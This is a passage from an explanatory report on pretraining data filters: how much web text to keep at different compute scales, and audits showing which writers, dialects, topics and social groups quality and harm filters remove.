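*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) measured how much a strict cut-off can hurt a model when good text is scarce. After 30 billion tokens, a model trained on the top 1% had a loss of 2.80. A model trained on the next 9% had a loss of 2.33, which is clearly better, even though the filter had ranked all of its training pages lower. Large developers face this shortage too, since the top tenth of Nemotron-CC has about 630 billion tokens and production models often train on more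 than 15 trillion.

Repetition isn't the only reason to loosen the filter. Apple's benchmark-matching experiments, in which the best share rose from 3% to 30% of the pool, didn't repeat text. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Ten times as much computation therefore raises the best share to keep by a factor of about 1.8. For Beam's pretraining run, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the formula gives 54%. Reflection kept 45% of its English web text. The two figures are surprisingly close given that the pool and classifier were different, but this could be a coincidence, since the formula comes from much smaller runs.

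Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. In their experiments, they found no clear relationship between computation and the best cut-off after allowing for noise, and they think the other result relies too heavily on extrapolation. Apple's benchmark-matching team also found a much more gradual shift when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer.

Reflection's trials support using a looser cut-off for larger models. Its developers divided the web text into 20 tiers by score and trained increasingly large models on the top few. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. *Beam Model Technical Report* says the developers "erred toward broader coverage" and kept nine tiers because the final run would be far larger than any of the trials. The choice of nine was therefore partly a guess about what would happen at a larger scale.

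A small trial model can train on the strictest selection without running out of text, which makes strict filters look better than they will be in the final run. Reflection therefore shrank the available text for each trial so that the small models repeated it about as often as the final model would.

With enough compute, a developer might stop filtering altogether. The formula would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but that figure is for Nemotron-CC, which had already been through basic cleaning and duplicate removal. Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ operations for the raw crawl, including text in every language, to beat a version cleaned by simple rules that kept 13% of it. They put the largest current pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

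Their other experiments suggest that large models can tolerate very bad text. They added web pages with shuffled words to an ordinary sample of the web. The smallest models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. The researchers expect fluent false statements to do more harm, since a model could learn the wrong facts from them. In a small check, pages that supported the correct answers to exam questions outnumbered pages that contradicted them by at least ten to one.

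### Repeating the best pages

Beam's developers, like Olmo 3's, dropped the lowest tiers and repeated the highest. They showed the model the best pages about twice, and all the kept pages 1.5 times on average. This was about 10% more efficient than repeating all the kept text equally.

Keeping more tiers is better for low-scoring writers. In the example with two groups, keeping the top 45% would retain 51% of the higher-scoring group's pages and 39% of the lower-scoring group's, a ratio of 1.3 instead of the 1.7 at the top tenth. But repeating the top pages restores some of the inequality. If a developer keeps the top half and, like Olmo 3's developers, includes the top 5% seven times, the lower-scoring group's share of the training text falls from 44% to 41%, even though the filter keeps the same pages. An auditor who only checks which pages were kept will miss this, and should count each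 page as many times as it appears in training.

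## Testing the filter on writers whose background is known

Web pages rarely identify their authors, so auditors test filters on writing whose origin they can trace. Two large studies did this, one with student newspapers and the other with pages where website owners describe themselves. Their results are partly out of date because they tested filters used for models and datasets from about 2019 to 2023, before DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers became common.

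### 910,000 articles from student newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues wanted one general kind of writing from many places. They chose American high school newspapers because so many use the same website template. They scraped 1.95 million articles and kept those that high schools published between 2010 and 2019, excluding photo and video pages and schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, covering every state.

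They then looked up each school's ZIP code and attached public statistics on home values, education, rural population and the school itself. These figures mostly describe the area rather than the student, so a poor teenager writing for a school in a rich ZIP code counts as coming from a rich area. Finally, they scored every article from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 points) with their copy of GPT-3's filter.

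The scores covered nearly the whole scale. An interview with a graduating senior, who advised younger students to drink lots of coffee, scored 0.001. A report on Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 0.99. Student articles generally scored lower than professional news, which is unsurprising because the classifier was trained partly on professional news.

The researchers used a regression to compare the 968 schools for which they had suitable data. A regression estimates how much the average score changes with one feature while the others stay fixed.

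| Difference between two schools | Estimated difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County's urban share 14 percentage points higher | +1 point |
| Share of adults with a college degree 17 percentage points higher | +1 point |
| Home values twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one public school has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county, where 55% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 13 points between their newspapers.

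All the features together explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Where a newspaper comes from is therefore a weak predictor of its score, and many rural papers must have outscored urban ones.

Some of the results also depend on the other variables in the regression. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school, the effect of home values was no longer statistically significant. When they added the Republican share of the 2016 vote instead, both home values and rural population lost significance. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the data can't separate the effects of rural population and voting very well. The researchers think wealth and geography explain differences in student writing more plausibly than parents' politics does, and that seems right. The effects of education and school size are better supported, because they held up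 in both versions.

The sample probably leaves out the poorest schools, which may have no online newspaper, and the richest, which may have built their own sites. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the trends would continue if these schools were added, but nobody has checked.

The study also reports average scores, but these don't determine how many articles a filter keeps. If every article in one newspaper scored 0.50, while half of another's scored 0.95 and the rest 0.05, both newspapers would average 0.50. GPT-3's random rule would keep about 3% of the first newspaper's articles and 32% of the second's. An auditor who wants to know whose writing reaches the model has to apply the actual selection rule to each article before averaging.

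### The effect of subject matter

The researchers also ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces from the same newspapers, using features of the articles instead of the schools. Software sorted the articles' vocabulary into ten topics. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one entirely about food. Compared with food, sports added 25 points, music 11 and movies 6, while the topic of Christmas, dresses and holidays took away 6.

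Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I" or "you" subtracted 5 points, which is as large as the estimated effect of several doublings in local home values. Third-person pronouns made no significant difference.

On these estimates, a student at the poor rural school could make up the whole 13-point gap by writing about the election instead of the cafeteria. This comparison is a little rough, because one regression covers opinion pieces and the other covers all articles. The first regression also did not control for what each newspaper covered. If schools in richer areas publish more political commentary and longer articles, that could produce some or all of the gap between schools.

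### Fact-checkers, examiners and prize juries

Gururangan and colleagues compared the score with three other standards to test whether it measured something worth having. If it did, someone could reasonably defend the gap by arguing that well-funded schools produce better journalism.

The first was factual reliability. In a test on about 17,600 articles, scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets didn't differ significantly. One article from an unreliable site, which cast doubt on the pandemic and blamed government psychological operations, scored 0.98.

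A test of writing ability used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The other six questions averaged between 0.04 and 0.22. A regression on both question and grade explained 71% of the variation in scores, almost all of it due to the question.

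Gururangan and colleagues note that people tend to answer the travel question with personal experiences. The classifier's use of word counts probably contributes too, since answers to the same question share many words.

The third standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Winning nonfiction and novels scored well, but winning poetry and plays scored lower than the amateur fiction in BookCorpus. This shows that the filter penalizes certain forms of writing, whatever their merit. The comparison included no ordinary poems, so we can't tell whether prizewinning poems score higher than ordinary ones. The prose winners may have had an advantage, since some came from Books3, which was part of the classifier's reference set.

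None of these standards is neutral. By 2016, white authors had won 84% of Pulitzers, and men had also won 84%, so a filter that agreed with the juries would have been skewed too. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the filter rewarded accuracy or skill.

### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary websites, which represent the web better than school newspapers do. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in their addresses, then paired each one with a random page from the same site. The first page identifies the site's owner, and the filter scores the second. If the nurse in Ohio had an "about me" page that mentioned her career, her post on peaches could be in the data.

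The collection covers 10.3 million sites, about a quarter of them run by individuals. A language model picked out the roles people gave themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", and the analysis used the 780 roles that appeared at least 1,000 times. Other software matched place names to countries for 63% of the sites. The country label was right for 91% of the pages in a hand-checked sample of 200.

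The comparisons leave out people who say nothing about themselves, and the random page may have been written by someone other than the site's owner. Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would introduce errors.

The researchers tested six quality filters and four programs that check whether a page is in English. Five of the quality filters score pages, and for each of these they looked at the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of all pages. If a filter treated every group alike, each group would have 10% of its pages in each tenth.

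| What the filter learned from | Topic most often in the top tenth | Role most often in the top tenth | Role most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | News, 27% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit links | News, 32% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
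| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Research and universities, 26% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia, using perplexity | Law, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewelry designer, 17% |

Reddit users link to a lot of news and technology, and the filter trained on their links gave high scores to writing by correspondents and programmers. The Wikipedia classifier gave high scores to writing by composers and sopranos. Lucy and colleagues conclude that such filters may be selecting for subject matter rather than quality.

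The last two filters both learned from Wikipedia, but their topic rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter scores a page by how well a simple model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. Its rankings were much closer to those of one of the English checks (0.86). The choice of method can therefore matter about as much as the choice of examples.

The sixth quality filter was a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, similar to Dolma's. It removed 47% of pages about fashion but only 19% of pages about law. Most of the fashion pages it removed were too short. Lucy and colleagues found that low-scoring pages of this kind often listed products or relied on pictures.

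### Individuals, organizations and prestige

Lucy and colleagues found that the GPT-3-style filter put 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth, compared with 8% of organizations' pages. Individuals also scored significantly higher within 46 of the 50 topics. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected organizations to do better, since they can afford editors.

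In the topic whose most typical words include "blog", "like" and "love", the GPT-3-style filter ranked 16% of pages in its top tenth and another 16% in its bottom tenth. Bloggers writing about similar things could therefore end up at opposite ends of the ranking, which an average score for the topic would have hidden.

People in more prestigious jobs tended to score higher, but not by much. Across 462 roles with survey ratings of prestige, the correlations between prestige and the five filters' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation between roles. Pay was not significantly related to the scores from any of the four classifiers. Both the prestige and pay data were American, although many of the website owners live elsewhere.

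The researchers also checked pages that used a lot of vocabulary specific to the owner's role. These pages scored even higher if the role already scored well, but the extra vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score if the role scored badly. A home inspector who writes in more detail about inspections may therefore get a lower score, which again suggests that the filters respond to subject matter.

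### Differences between countries

Geography had its largest effect in the language check, which usually comes before the quality filter. One of the four programs, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a single low-scoring topic, equipment and manufacturing. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

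They found two causes. The programs misread some English text as another language, especially text with foreign names, and many pages really did mix languages, perhaps giving the same information in English and Chinese.

The quality classifiers showed much smaller differences. Lucy and colleagues regressed the GPT-3-style filter's scores on topic, continent, length, whether the owner was an individual, and whether the country was one of five core English-speaking ones. News pages scored almost one standard deviation higher than pages about cleaning and repairs. The largest difference between continents was 0.09 standard deviations, less than the effect of doubling a page's length (0.14).

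Pages from the core English-speaking countries scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than others, all else equal. After adding the effect of continent, an American page scores slightly lower than an African page of the same length on the same topic. This gives little support to the idea that the filter simply rewards American writers. However, the comparison covers only pages that had already passed a basic English check, and the people who publish such pages in Africa may be unusually well educated.

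### Is it the writer or the subject?

GPT-3's filter did not use writers' ZIP codes or job titles, so if rural students scored lower, something in their text must have caused it, whether that was the topic, the length, the grammar or the use of "I". It is useful to ask how much of a gap between writers comes from what they write about and how much from the way they write. Researchers call a group's background and its subjects confounded when the two go together.

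The simplest way to separate them is to compare writers within each topic. In the invented example below, group A writes mostly news and group B mostly about crafts.

| | Share of A's pages | Share of B's pages | A's retention rate | B's retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60% | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Crafts | 40% | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| All pages | 100% | 100% | 14% | 6.4% |

Overall, the filter keeps A's pages at more than twice the rate of B's. If B wrote about the same mix of subjects as A, and the filter's rate for B within each subject didn't change, the filter would keep 11.2% of B's pages (0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 4%). So 4.8 points of the 7.6-point gap come from subject matter, and the other 2.8 come from differences within subjects.

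The split depends on which group's mix of subjects the auditor uses. If A wrote about B's subjects, the filter would keep 8% of A's pages, and the gap between the groups would be only 1.6 percentage points. But in this example the ratio between the groups is 1.25 with either mix, so the ratio is a better figure to report.

Gururangan and colleagues could similarly have added each newspaper's mix of topics to the regression on schools. Without that control, the study shows that rural schools' newspapers get lower scores overall, but not that the filter penalizes rural students who write about the same things as urban ones.

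Adjusting for topic can miss differences within a topic, because even fifty topics are very broad. A restaurant review and a post on bottling peaches could both count as food. An auditor can also adjust for too much. Two groups' writing may differ in its use of "I", so holding that constant would remove part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

Essay collections avoid the first problem because the writers all answer the same question. The essays in *Who Writes What* (2025) come from 2,569 Asian learners of English, with each writer's sex and level of English on record. Each person wrote one essay about banning smoking in restaurants and one about part-time jobs. An auditor could compare men with women on the same question, then compare each person's two essays to measure how much the question alone changes the score. The TOEFL results suggest using more than two questions, because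 if nearly every answer to a question scores about 0.04, no group can score much lower than another.

Other collections cover different groups. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyzes writing style, includes exam answers from speakers of 16 native languages and blog posts labeled by the writer's age and gender. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) gathered comments from Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or age. The blog posts and comments are more like ordinary web text than the exam answers are, but their writers chose their own topics, so the auditor would have to adjust for topic again.

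A study of another kind of ranking suggests that both explanations can be partly true. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested commercial language models that ranked writing without being told who wrote it. Topic, length, sentiment and related features accounted for a meaningful share, but not all, of the differences between groups of authors. After adjustment for these features, some of the largest gaps by education and income disappeared, but the models still ranked authors aged 65 and over higher and those aged 25 to 34 lower. These models aren't pretraining filters, so the sizes of the gaps don't apply to such filters.

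The cause of a gap matters to whoever has to fix the filter, though it makes little difference to people whose pages were removed. Ranking pages within topics, as Olmo 3's pipeline does, would remove much of a gap caused by subject matter, although the developers' choice of how much to take from each topic could bring it back. It wouldn't help a group that scores lower on every subject. Helping that group would take different examples or a different definition of good writing. Some people will say that a gap caused by subject matter isn't unfair, because a developer is entitled to want more science than crafts.

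### What is known about newer filters

No one seems to have published a repeat of either study on a filter from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 review by Ziems and colleagues still relies on the 2022 and 2024 papers to discuss which writers' text filters remove. Newer audits mostly cover other questions. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 filters on African American Language, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested harm filters on sentences that mention social groups.

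In *QuRating*, the closest thing to a modern repeat, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. They trained a smaller model to imitate its choices, then used that model to select 10% of the pages in Lucy and colleagues' data.

When selecting for educational value, the filter kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of pages about fashion. It kept 18% of pages by pathologists and 6% of pages by people who described themselves as a band. When selecting for expertise, it kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy". Rates varied much less by region, from 8% to 10% for educational value and from 8% to 12% for writing style, with Europe slightly ahead on style.

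Wettig and colleagues describe these rates as slightly more balanced than those for the older filters. This is partly because they selected pages at random with a mild preference for high scores. At each draw, a page scoring one standard deviation above average was only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average page. When they took the top 10% instead, the differences were far larger.

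These results are the best available hint about FineWeb-Edu, which also relies on a language model's judgment of educational value. They suggest it would score teachers and researchers high and shops and musicians low. But the two filters use different prompts and graders, and the newer filters also differ in which pages they favor. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot and found that only 368 of the top 1,000 websites for each were the same.

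An auditor could fill much of this gap fairly easily. Lucy and colleagues released their dataset, and both classifiers are public, so the auditor could score the same 10.3 million sites and compare the results with those of the older filters. Repeating the school newspaper study would be harder because Gururangan and colleagues released only the scores and statistics for each school. They withheld the articles because the writers were minors.

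A third option is to identify the countries that documents in FineWeb itself come from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign a country or territory to 25.6% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb, so an auditor could compare the two and calculate a retention rate for each country.

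The rates would be for the places that web addresses suggest, which may not be where the authors live. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating the labels as author locations. When a page's code declared a region, even the labels they trust most matched it only 41% of the time. Almost three-quarters of the documents, quite possibly including the nurse's blog, have no label, often because an address ending in .com doesn't indicate a place.

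## Testing the filter on dialects and on mentions of social groups

Most web pages have neither a country label nor an "about me" page, so auditors also look for clues in the text itself. Dialect suggests that a member of a group wrote the page, even if it never mentions the group, while words that refer to the group show that the page mentions it, whoever the author is. Auditors have to test for both, because a filter could keep every law professor's article on same-sex marriage and still drop nearly all Black teenagers' posts about skateboarding.

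### African American Language in 12 corpora

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. It has its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues measured how much African American Language appears in 12 open pretraining corpora.

They used a classifier that earlier researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census figures on race. It estimates how likely a text is to be African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned or other English. Deas and colleagues flagged a text when African American was the most likely of the four. Some of the results:

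| Corpus | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM's filtered corpus | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

That is about one text in 560 for RedPajama-v2 and one in 110,000 for FineWeb-Edu. Judging by the difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's filter kept flagged texts at about a thirtieth of its average rate. Subject matter could explain much of this. Most of the flagged C4 texts whose websites the researchers could categorize came from entertainment sites, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt favors pages that resemble school lessons.

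Deas and colleagues call the dialect underrepresented compared with its speakers' share of the US population. That baseline is hard to meet, because people all over the world write English web pages and many speakers of the dialect presumably publish in mainstream English. The dialect's share of all English text online would be a fairer baseline, but nobody knows that share.

The detector also makes many mistakes. Three annotators who speak the dialect and have studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 and the version of C4 made without the word list. They found features of the dialect in 45% of texts to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, so the detector was wrong more often when it was more confident. Weighted by the number of texts at each probability level, the overall share with dialect features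 was about 42%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

The true shares could therefore be less than half of those in the table. They could also be higher than those listed, since the detector must miss some dialect, such as a few lines of conversation in a long mainstream article.

Some of the text that does contain the dialect is a poor guide to how people speak. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found its features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of those texts didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were company posts that used the dialect to sound fashionable. About 12% of the flagged C4 texts shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. The detector also flagged text in Hawaiian Creole, which shares some spellings and grammar with the dialect.

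### How 16 filters scored the dialect

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of African American and White-aligned texts from RedPajama-v2, each labeled by the detector with a probability of at least 0.8. The filters included DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, language checks, and toxicity classifiers. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American texts lower average scores.

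This is weaker evidence of a penalty for dialect than it first appears. In C4, annotators found the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts above the 0.8 threshold, so the experiment may mostly have compared lists of rappers with ordinary web pages. The African American texts were also about a third shorter on average, and the researchers didn't match the two sets by topic. Length and topic both strongly affected scores from GPT-3's filter. The experiment also compared average scores, not retention rates.

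Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as their standard of good writing. This is surprising, because Ziems and colleagues expect such filters to preserve mainly Standard American English. The lists of artists might explain this result, since Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and albums, but this is a guess. Filters whose examples mixed Wikipedia with books and Reddit links apparently still favored mainstream English.

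A further experiment compared conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The texts again differed in length, with tweets averaging about 20 words or tokens and songs about 440. But the result makes it harder to argue that the filters simply reject the dialect's grammar, because the transcripts are the closest of the three to everyday speech.

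Few such transcripts are available online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than filtering does. Their counts partly support this, since the share was under 0.2% even in the least filtered corpus. But FineWeb-Edu's share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, so its filter also has a large effect.

Adding more of the dialect wouldn't necessarily help its speakers. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without speakers' involvement could invade their privacy or spread caricatures. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) asked Black Americans what they wanted from language models. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and were more interested in the dialect in informal ones. A model that answers in mainstream English still has to understand people who don't write in it. Models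 have also shown prejudice against speakers of the dialect, but we can't tell from counts of training texts whether filters contributed to that.

### What the C4 word list removed

The best-known study of a harm filter, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a dataset Google researchers had made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The Google researchers removed every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove an article by the nurse in Ohio about safe sex for older patients.

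The list removed under 8% of the documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million. But it removed 21% of the tokens, reducing them from 198 billion to 156 billion, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept. Longer documents have more chances to include a banned word. If such words occurred at random once in every 10,000 words, a 500-word post would have a 5% chance of containing one, and a 20,000-word report would have an 86% chance.

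Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the documents. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

To find which social groups the list affected most, they searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal:

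log [P(term and removal) ÷ (P(term) × P(removal))]

This score equals the logarithm of a ratio, the removal rate for documents that mention the term divided by the rate for all documents. If the list removed 8% of all documents but 32% of those that mentioned the term, the ratio would be 4 and its base-2 logarithm would be 2. A score of 0 would mean that the list removed documents with the term at the average rate. Terms for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than racial and ethnic terms.

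The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

Dodge and colleagues also tested for dialect, using the tweet-based detector that Deas and colleagues later used. The list removed 42% of the documents the detector labeled African American and 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labeled White-aligned. The figure for African American documents is similar in Deas and colleagues' counts, at 37%. The detector's errors affect these numbers too. Some of the 42% were probably rap lyrics or pages about rappers, which can contain a lot of swearing.

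Even without the list, only about 0.1% of C4's documents had the African American label. C4's makers had already dropped any page that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English, which may have removed more of the dialect before either team counted it.

### How common harm filters are

*What Are They Filtering Out?*, by Stranisci and Hardmeier, surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and their data, and classifies how developers tried to keep harmful text out of pretraining. Its table usually lists only the latest model in a family, and a model can appear more than once.

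| Approach | Models listed |
|---|---|
| Reports that mention no approach | 10 |
| Using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia | 7 |
| Choosing pages through a rule of thumb, such as Reddit votes | 5 |
| Quality filter | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 4 |
| An internal safety policy | 4 |
| Word lists and other rules | 3 |
| Human involvement in building the data | 3 |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 1 |

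The survey lists only six different models under toxicity classifiers or under word lists and rules. That is probably an undercount, because developers may have used filters they didn't report. The survey includes GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 but nothing from 2026, so it can't show what developers do now. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that reports had become less informative over time. In several cases, outsiders can learn only that the company removed harmful content according to its own policy.

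Falcon was trained largely on RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering web pages with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in each page's address. RefinedWeb's developers found that commonly used blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. Such a mistake could remove every blog on a platform before any software analyzed their text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text whose developers still filtered for toxicity. They also applied a version of DCLM's quality classifier to web text, but set the cut-off extremely low to remove only noise.

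Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples from an August 2024 crawl. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could match to entries in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. They grouped these people by gender and as "Western" or "post-colonial", a category that included minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

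| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

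C4's list, a harm filter, removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so few that women's share of all mentions would fall only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit links would raise women's share to 24.7%. If a developer used both filters, an auditor who looked only at the harm filter would wrongly conclude that filtering had lowered women's share.

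The removal rates are low partly because the test covered people in Wikidata. They are mostly public figures such as politicians, actors and writers, and news sites write about them in formal language. The test covered words like "lesbian" or "immigrant" only when they appeared near a famous name.

The word lists also made some odd matches. The five most common matches for Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, included "married to" and "of white". "Dick" was among the most common matches for C4's list, and in sentences about public figures it was presumably sometimes a man's name. Classifiers avoid such errors but often flag different sentences as toxic. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, only 36% were also flagged by Profanity Check, which *The Pile* had used.

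The quality filters could not replace either method, because both would slightly increase the proportion of training text that a harm filter had flagged. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

### Flag rates for gender and region

In 2026, researchers audited four harm filters using Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The filters were C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's filter and HateBERT, a language model retrained to detect abuse.

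| People mentioned | C4's word list | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

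Of the four filters, only C4's word list flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Dolma's filter and Hatebase flagged them slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The audit is good evidence against C4's word list, but it doesn't show that pretraining filters in general flag mentions of transgender people more often.

The pattern was more consistent in three guardrails. These models check a chatbot's conversations while people use it, but they don't decide what goes into pretraining. One of them, Llama-Guard, flagged 38.1% of mentions of transgender people and 21.5% of mentions of cisgender people. The other two also had large gaps.

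The audited sentences can't have been typical of the web, because C4's list flagged nearly half of those about men, compared with around 2% of the mentions of well-known men in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples. The audited sentences probably included far more sexual material, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates.

Even those differences don't measure how often a filter makes mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 90% of pornographic sentences and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. Suppose also that 500 of 1,000 sentences about group A are pornographic, compared with 100 of 1,000 about group B. The filter would flag 475 sentences about A (450 correctly and 25 by mistake) and 135 about B (90 correctly and 45 by mistake). A's flag rate would be about three and a half times B's, even though the filter wrongly flags the same share of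 harmless sentences about each group. To show that a filter is unfair to A, an auditor has to label the sentences by hand and compare how often the filter flags harmless ones about each group.

### Why were nearly all the Central American sentences flagged?

The word list flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, and ordinary sentences about Guatemalans or Hondurans rarely do. The 99.3% figure therefore doesn't reflect prejudice against Central Americans, even though it looks extreme.

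A very small sample isn't the explanation, because there must have been more than 400 of these sentences. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, and with 400 or fewer, even one flagged sentence would round to a higher figure.

Repetition is a more likely cause. Pornography and escort sites often produce large numbers of pages from one template, changing only a name, a city or a nationality. If most of the sentences came from such a template, one banned word in it would cause a filter to flag almost all of them. This would also explain why the filters disagreed so sharply. Hatebase and Dolma's filter flagged Central Americans much *less* often than Western Europeans, as you would expect if the template was sexual but contained no slurs.

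Repetition also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If n sentences come in groups of m, and sentences in the same group have a correlation of ρ in whether a filter flags them, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent sentences. With 500 sentences from five websites, 100 from each, and a correlation of 0.9, the result is between five and six. A test that counted all 500 separately would find a highly significant difference based on what amounts to a handful of pages.

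The template explanation is a guess, but it is easy to check by removing near-copies and counting the websites that remain. If the rate stayed close to 99% across hundreds of unrelated sites, the result would be much more worrying. Until someone does this check, the figure isn't reliable evidence of how filters treat writing about Central Americans.

### What people would keep, and the case for removal

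Two interns also read 500 sentences from the 2026 audit and decided which they would keep. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Their reasons for keeping sentences included practical information, political viewpoints and accounts of personal experience. For example, Dolma's filter flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one intern objected that removing it would lose useful health information.

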